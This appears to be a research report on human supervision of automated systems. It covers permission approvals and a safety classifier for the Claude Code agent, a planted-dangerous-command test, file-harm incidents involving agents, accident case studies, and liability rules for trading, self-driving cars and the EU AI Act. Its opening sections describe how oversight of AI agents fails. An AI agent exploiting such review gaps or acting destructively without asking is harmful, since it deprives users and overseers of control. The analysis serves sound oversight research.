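Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take a particular action. But they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97 percent figure is weak evidence of how carefully people review the requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, almost the same as someone who approves them all without reading. The figure also omits many actions, because a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people use more judgment before the work begins, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

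A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

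Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If they behaved the same way with the classifier in place, using both would stop 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, an improvement of about 0.6 percentage points. A supervisor who prevents some losses when working alone may therefore prevent hardly any once a good automatic check is running.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. A full comparison would also need to show how often people and the classifier refuse harmless commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

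Approval rates can rise over time too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people's reviews of code written by AI agents, found that approval rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for another agent, Devin, but by no more than 2 points for Codex and Cursor. The paper warned against attributing these differences to the agents themselves.

Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Reviewers could be becoming less strict with experience, but all three agents may also have improved during the same period. The data contained too few suitable comparisons to distinguish between these explanations.

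Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Their accounts suggest that habit and fatigue explain some approvals, but do not show how many.

Some approval requests also give people too little information to make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain almost anything. Someone approving it has little more independent evidence than a clerk who sees only a fraud system's recommendation.

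People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving single actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent do more without approval but interrupted it more often. A user who approves everything but stops the agent at the right moment could prevent more harm than one who reads every request. To find out whether this happens, a company would need records of what the agent did and when the person stepped in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 percent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

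### Does automation weaken the sense of responsibility?

Supervisors' sense of responsibility can affect how closely they watch and whether they step in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that there is growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. It reports studies of what leads drivers to take back control of self-driving cars. In the first study, people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware of the situation around them.

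The same people generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take control in an emergency. This is weak evidence that automation made them feel less responsible. It is stronger evidence that accepting responsibility did not make them more likely to say they would take control.

The factory experiments give more direct evidence. Both the more accurate and the less accurate students felt they had contributed less when they used the more accurate aid. They also rated how far they agreed that a person using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate aid. For the more accurate aid, it was 5.0 among the more accurate students and 4.3 among the less accurate ones.

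Douer and Meyer found that the students' ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed. But the ratings roughly followed the students' measured shares, which were also lower with the better aid, so the students were not simply avoiding responsibility.

Douer and Meyer suggested continuously showing operators how well they perform, how well the system performs and how much they themselves contribute. This could have helped the less accurate students, who trusted themselves too much. But a supervisor who learns that their decisions almost never matter might pay less attention, or start interfering just to have some influence.

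## Who is blamed, and who pays, after an automated system fails?

The consequences a supervisor faces after a failure may not match how much influence they had over it. Blame is the judgment that someone was at fault. Punishment is a penalty, such as dismissal, a fine or a prison sentence. Payment is the money that covers the damage. After a plane crash, newspapers may blame the pilot while prosecutors charge nobody and the airline's insurer pays the passengers' families.

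### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who worked at the research institute Data & Society, argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure despite having little control over the system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while harming the operator. This can happen without anyone intending it.

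Elish developed the idea from two accidents, one of which was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, but it stuck open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply could not reach the reactor's cooling system because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the mistake.

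The operators also had no direct reading of an important water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Their decision made the accident much worse. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and its designers had left important readings out of the control room. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

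The other accident was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift, a condition called a stall. The airplane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The pilots could not feel each other's movements through the controls, and one pushed forward at one point while the other pulled back.

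The French investigators' report covered the sensors, the feedback from the airplane's systems and the crew's training as well as the pilots' actions, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this airplane.

Elish argued that official rules contribute to the pattern. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover control, only the pilot appears to have malfunctioned. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

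Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known accidents involving massive overdoses. The screen indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians delivered more. Newspapers blamed the computer, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault after months of inquiry. Elish inferred that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form soon after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has established the causes.

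This is good evidence that the pattern occurs, but a few well-known accidents cannot show how common it is. Elish also studied how people perceive fault, not who is legally liable, and an operator whom the newspapers blame may never be penalized or have to pay anything.

### Experiments on blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control. Participants read about a car that hit and killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main driver, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

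In some scenarios, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the backup's average rating was between 82 and 86, compared with about 20 for the main driver, who had done nothing wrong. Whether the backup was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

The results changed when both drivers made a mistake: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Participants in the first study rated human drivers about 17 points higher than machines. The table gives the average ratings from the second study, in which 382 people judged cars with shared control. Other participants judged a fully autonomous car for comparison.

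| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | None | Not a driver | 76 |

A supervisor's job most resembles the arrangement in which a machine is the main driver and a human is the backup. The machine's rating was 16 points lower in that arrangement than in the fully autonomous car, although it made the same mistake in both. The first study makes it less likely that people were simply dividing the blame between two drivers, because a machine's rating was 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human.

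The researchers found that participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, which suggests that lower expectations of machines do not explain why people excused the machines' mistakes. The gap also disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so people do not favor machines in every shared failure.

Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars, and suggested that governments might need to set national safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits. The experiments support that concern only indirectly, because participants read a short description in which neither driver had an excuse, while jurors may spend weeks hearing what the driver was doing and what the company knew.

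Other research suggests that people blame supervisors less as automation increases. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews several such studies. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible at higher levels of vehicle automation, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

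These results are compatible with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, because a supervisor may receive less blame than an ordinary driver would and still receive more than the machine when both fail. According to the review, people can continue to hold humans responsible even when the automation performs most of the task.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the safety driver behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

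The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward where she had put it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up only one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed the account of the phone and said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees.

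The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a "vehicle", a "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object, so it could not use her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company's safety drivers said they routinely saw this.

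The software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the safety driver take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the crash, even though a slower impact might have been less severe. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radar signals might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

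Uber's managers had made the safety driver's job harder about five months earlier. Test cars had previously carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The safety driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

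Cameras in the cars recorded the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

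The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, but the public can still take "probable cause" as a verdict.

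Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked another county's attorney to decide whether to charge the company. In a letter of March 4, 2019, that attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not give her reasons. She returned the case to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see.

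In September 2020, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor argued that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that by putting her in the car alone, Uber had made such a crash a matter of time.

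Uber suspended the driver after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. The company settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. It also lost permission to test autonomous cars in Arizona.

The driver fits Elish's description only partly. She had a brake pedal, a clear rule against using a phone and probably enough time to prevent the death. But Uber's managers knew that other safety drivers had broken the same rule, and they had removed the second employee from the car and rarely checked the camera footage. Prosecutors charged only the driver, although decisions by both the driver and the company had removed chances to save Herzberg.

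### Benavides v. Tesla

The Tempe driver was an employee, but someone supervising their own partly automated car on a personal trip has no employer to share the blame. In April 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

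Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot where it was unsuitable, used a camera to check the driver's attention and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

Tesla owed 33 percent of the compensation, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter similar conduct. The jury valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Tesla's share was about $19.5 million. Its share of Angulo's losses was $23.1 million, so it owed about $42.6 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the verdict as a warning that blaming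 the driver might no longer work with juries.

The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Paying 67 percent of the compensation instead would have cost the driver about $86 million. Hardly any driver could pay that, so his share of the fault is a poor guide to what the plaintiffs could have collected from him.

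In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside because the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs told the court that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

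Business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They pointed out that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. They also argued that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for no reason and cause other collisions. Their members have an interest in limiting such verdicts, but the driver's use of the accelerator is a serious difficulty for the plaintiffs because it makes the driver more than a supervisor who failed to notice the system's mistake.

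The court could also uphold the finding against Tesla but reduce the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to limit them to three times the compensation if it did not overturn the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

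The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the maker, which is broadly what one would expect from the blame experiments. But nothing in those experiments suggested that jurors would also order the maker to pay $200 million in punitive damages. A jury can hold a driver mainly responsible and still want to punish the company that designed and marketed the system.

### The British Post Office and Horizon

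In Britain, faulty accounting software called Horizon led to debts and criminal convictions for subpostmasters, the people who ran local post offices. Fujitsu supplied the software to the Post Office. The case shows how an organization can shift a loss onto the people who use its software. It offers little evidence about failures of supervision, because subpostmasters used Horizon to record their branches' transactions and were not supervising an automated process.

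Suppose a branch had £20,000 in cash, but a software error made Horizon show that it should have £25,000. The accounts would show a shortfall of £5,000 even though no money was missing. If the Post Office accepted Horizon's figure, the subpostmaster could have to pay the £5,000 out of their own money.

The Post Office held some people liable for money it had supposedly lost, and others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The BBC reported that more than 900 subpostmasters had been wrongly accused, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* said around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

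The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reported that witnesses had been very reluctant to accept this. The inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide because of their experiences and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves.

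Blame and much of the payment have since moved to the Post Office. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair reported that 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion, an average of about £132,000 each. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepted a recommendation to explain publicly what "full and fair" redress means. The inquiry had recommended that claimants receive what they could expect a judge to award them in a civil case.

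Punishment of those responsible has been much slower. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, on the campaign website Post Office Scandal, reported that the rest of the inquiry's report could not appear before September 2026 and would probably take longer. Police were waiting for that report before recommending charges to prosecutors. Subpostmasters had already gone to prison, paid money they did not owe and waited years for compensation. Compensation cannot undo a prison sentence, and some people died before receiving any.

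### What a supervisor stands to lose

Supervisors seldom pay for the whole loss. Employers are usually liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, and the largest losses are more than any individual could pay. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Knight Capital and Citigroup's London firm bore their own trading losses, and the Citigroup firm also paid the regulators' fines. Courts can also make designers pay, as the Tesla verdict shows, although an appeals court may still overturn it.

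Some of the supervisors people blame are partly at fault. The NTSB found that the Tempe driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and the driver in the Tesla case was looking for his phone while pressing the accelerator. A supervisor's carelessness and a company's poor design or management, such as leaving out a simple safeguard, do not excuse each other.

The more common economic risk for a supervisor is losing a job or a professional license. Suppose a supervisor who earns $60,000 a year misses a fault that costs the company $10 million. The company dismisses the supervisor, who takes six months to find similar work and loses $30,000 in pay. That is 0.3 percent of the company's loss, but it could use up a family's savings. The supervisor would have lost the same amount if the fault had cost the company $100 million.

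As supervisors take on more machines, their chance of being on duty for a costly fault can rise sharply. In the earlier example of aggregation, a supervisor with 5 units missed one fault every two years on average, while one with 50 units missed 20 faults a year. If each missed fault carried a 1 percent chance of dismissal, the yearly risk of dismissal would rise from about 0.5 percent to 18 percent. A sensible employer would expect more missed faults from someone with ten times as many units. If an employer judges each fault separately, it could dismiss supervisors for faults they missed because of the workload it gave them.

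Criminal charges are much rarer, but an employer cannot serve a prison sentence or probation for an employee. Debt is a greater danger for people without an employer to cover the loss. For example, someone who runs AI agents for their own small business could have to repay customers after an agent makes a mistake, even if a larger company designed the agent.

| Case | Blame | Punishment | Payment |
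|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Early news coverage blamed the operators | Outside the scope of Elish's study | Outside the scope of Elish's study |
| Air France 447 | American news coverage concentrated on the pilots | The pilots died in the crash | Outside the scope of Elish's study |
| Therac-25 | Newspapers blamed the computer | Outside the scope of Elish's study | Lawsuits sought payment from the manufacturer |
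| Uber in Tempe | Public attention focused on the driver; the NTSB named both the driver's inattention and Uber's failures as causes | The driver received three years' probation; Uber lost permission to test in Arizona | Uber settled with the family; the driver lost her job |
| Benavides v. Tesla | The jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla | The jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, under appeal | The driver settled; the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $42.6 million in compensation, under appeal |
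| Post Office Horizon | The Post Office blamed subpostmasters; the inquiry later found that its employees knew or should have known of the errors | Courts convicted subpostmasters and sent some to prison | Subpostmasters paid for false shortfalls; redress schemes later paid more than £1.2 billion |

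## How do laws divide responsibility between makers, companies and supervisors?

Juries, prosecutors and inquiries divided responsibility in those cases after the damage was done. Legislators can also divide it beforehand, by giving each party duties and deciding who pays. They have done this in detail for automated trading and driverless vehicles, and the European Union (EU) has begun to do it for AI. The rules differ on who must build limits into the system, who must provide enough supervisors and give them authority, what a supervisor must do, and who pays for a loss.

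### Trading limits in the United States

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule applies to any broker that can trade directly on an exchange, including one that lets customers trade under its identifying code. Before the rule, some customers sent orders straight to exchanges without any check by the broker, a practice traders called "naked" access.

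The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrated the danger with the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. At $6 million a second, even a supervisor who responded within 10 seconds would be too late to stop the first $60 million of orders.

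The rule therefore requires limits that work before an order reaches the exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an inappropriate price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the other regulatory checks, but it remains responsible for the whole system.

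The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them. This gives the executive a personal reason to ask whether the limits exist and work. According to *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the certificate is based on the firm's periodic tests of its controls, so a chief executive who signs after weak tests may still know little about the limits.

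The rule specifies much less about the people who monitor trading. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule sets no minimum number of staff and no response time. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code. When the SEC enforced the rule over Knight Capital's losses, it brought the case against the firm alone.

Individuals can still face penalties under other parts of US securities law. The SEC can act against someone at a brokerage who fails to reasonably supervise another person who then breaks the law. That provision fits the head of a trading desk better than a trader who supervises software, because it covers the supervision of people. FINRA also requires some people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it, so they can face the same professional discipline as traders.

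### Staffing and stop controls in the European Union

The EU's rules for trading firms cover supervision in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its algorithms, and to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people who run those algorithms. The UK kept these rules in its own law when it left the EU.

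The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor the trading in real time. They must respond to problems promptly and take corrective action where necessary. The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. In the SEC's example, the algorithm would place 5,000 orders worth $30 million in that time.

The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits. Before using an algorithm, a firm must cap the price, value and number of its orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit might have stopped Knight's faulty router within seconds, depending on the number the firm chose.

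Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that used it would still have to sell whatever the algorithm had already bought.

The regulation also limits what one person can override. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to submit, the risk management function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorize it. The firm can do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. At Citigroup, the trader could override the soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

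A firm that buys software from a vendor remains fully responsible for these duties. It needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet them, which gives it a reason to question the vendor. But the regulation places no matching duty on the vendor, so a firm that wants the vendor to share a loss generally has to rely on their contract. EU law also lets national regulators penalize individuals responsible for a breach, including members of a firm's management.

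### Named executives in the United Kingdom

Britain's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility for a financial firm's activities to named executives. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the responsible executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Conduct rules also require most other staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, so a trader who supervises an algorithm carelessly can face a fine or a ban.

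Regulators can penalise an executive for failing to oversee a supplier, as they did at TSB, a British bank. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. The executive had not written the software or operated it on the day, but had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier adequately.

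It is less clear what steps would be reasonable when an AI system makes decisions itself. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, concluded that regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, including on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. Aveni (2026), which sells AI software to financial firms, noted that the committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

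On July 6, the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that its board commissioned. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reported that no respondents wanted to change the regime's basic model of accountability. The review agreed that the regime worked well where AI supports human decisions. But Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) noted the review's concern that more autonomous and opaque systems could make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control.

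Suppose a bank's AI agent moves customers' savings between accounts overnight. The responsible executive cannot check each transfer, so they must take any reasonable steps beforehand, by testing the agent, limiting the size of transfers and setting up a way to detect mistakes. Even then, the executive may not know whether a regulator would consider the testing sufficient.

The FCA answered the committee with examples instead of new rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, describes good practice and areas for improvement. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes having senior managers take reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their areas and treating human oversight as more than "a box-ticking exercise". The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and that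 their staff had no clear way to escalate problems.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). His criticism is fair about executives' personal risk. Examples help a firm that has done almost nothing, but executives cannot tell from them how much is enough, and the first clear answer may come from a case against someone who misjudged it. A precise rule would also have a disadvantage, because the same number of tests could be too many for a chatbot and too few for an agent that makes payments.

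The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents in finance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The framework would cover the agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them and who is accountable.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars on public roads in approved areas since July 2021. It creates a role called "technical supervision" for a person outside the car who can switch off its driving system and approve maneuvers. The Act divides duties among this person, the maker and the car's keeper, meaning whoever runs the car and pays its costs.

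The maker must provide a car that can drive in its approved area without a human driver. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then suggests a maneuver and sends the supervisor the data needed to assess it. The maker must also show that the car's electronics and radio link are secure, and offer training to the people who will operate the car.

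The owner has to maintain the car and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. A government ordinance of 2022 adds requirements for that person's qualifications. The supervisor has four duties:

- Approve a suggested maneuver if the data shows that it is safe.
- Switch off the driving system immediately when the car signals that this is necessary.
- Assess the car's reports about its own condition and take any safety measures needed.
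- Contact the passengers and take any safety measures needed when the car puts itself into a state of minimal risk.

These duties mostly begin when the car sends a signal, so the supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. For example, if a delivery truck blocks its lane, the car stops and suggests crossing a solid line to get past. If the supervisor is helping another car, the blocked car waits, as at level 5 on the scale of automation. The car must also refuse any maneuver from the supervisor that would endanger someone.

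This is a much easier job than that of the Tempe safety driver, who had to notice an emergency that the car had not yet recognized. It also allows one person to supervise a large fleet. If each car works alone for 10 hours between requests and then needs 5 minutes of help, the fan-out is 600 / 5 + 1, or 121 cars. The Act does not limit the number of cars per supervisor. It relies on the car to detect when it needs help, so a car that makes an error without detecting it may never call its supervisor.

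A victim can claim from the car's owner without proving that anyone was at fault. This rule limits total compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million, twice the limit for an ordinary car. A larger claim requires proof of fault. The owner must have liability insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. A victim can also claim against the maker if the car was defective.

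German law does not treat the technical supervisor as the driver. It presumes that a driver involved in an accident was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise, but a victim who sues the supervisor has to prove negligence. If the claim succeeds, the compulsory insurance should pay. Prosecutors could still charge a supervisor whose negligence killed or injured someone, and insurance cannot cover a criminal sentence.

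### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter definition of self-driving. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes systems that depend on an alert person to correct their mistakes, such as Uber's test car and the Tesla Autopilot involved in the Benavides crash.

Every self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives. The government can fine this company, order it to fix a problem, or withdraw the car's authorization. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information.

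Some of these cars will still carry a person who may have to take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person generally cannot be guilty of an offense arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for other things, including insurance and being fit to drive.

If the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and give them time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out. Suppose a car gives its user 10 seconds to take over before leaving a motorway. If it hits another car after 5 seconds, the user is not criminally responsible for its driving. If the user ignores the demand and the collision happens after 15 seconds, a court can treat them as the driver. The user's protection depends on whether the period is long enough for someone who has been reading or watching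 a film. Boeing's four-second assumption raised a similar problem.

A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, a company that detects and responds to problems during the journey. Its employees may do this from a control room. They do not have the user-in-charge's immunity, which applies only to a person in the car. They have little need of it while the car drives itself, because they are not driving. But if an employee steers the car remotely, a court could treat them as its driver, even if delayed video contributed to a crash.

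Compensation works differently from criminal responsibility. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, the operator or the user was at fault.

Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026 and aim to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Courts have therefore had little chance to apply the immunity.

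### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It divides most duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it at work. In this report's terms, the provider is the designer and the deployer is the company whose managers put the system to use. The main duties on human oversight apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people for loans.

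Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals mainly with the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let supervisors understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. It must also let them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, but it can leave others for the deployer to carry out.

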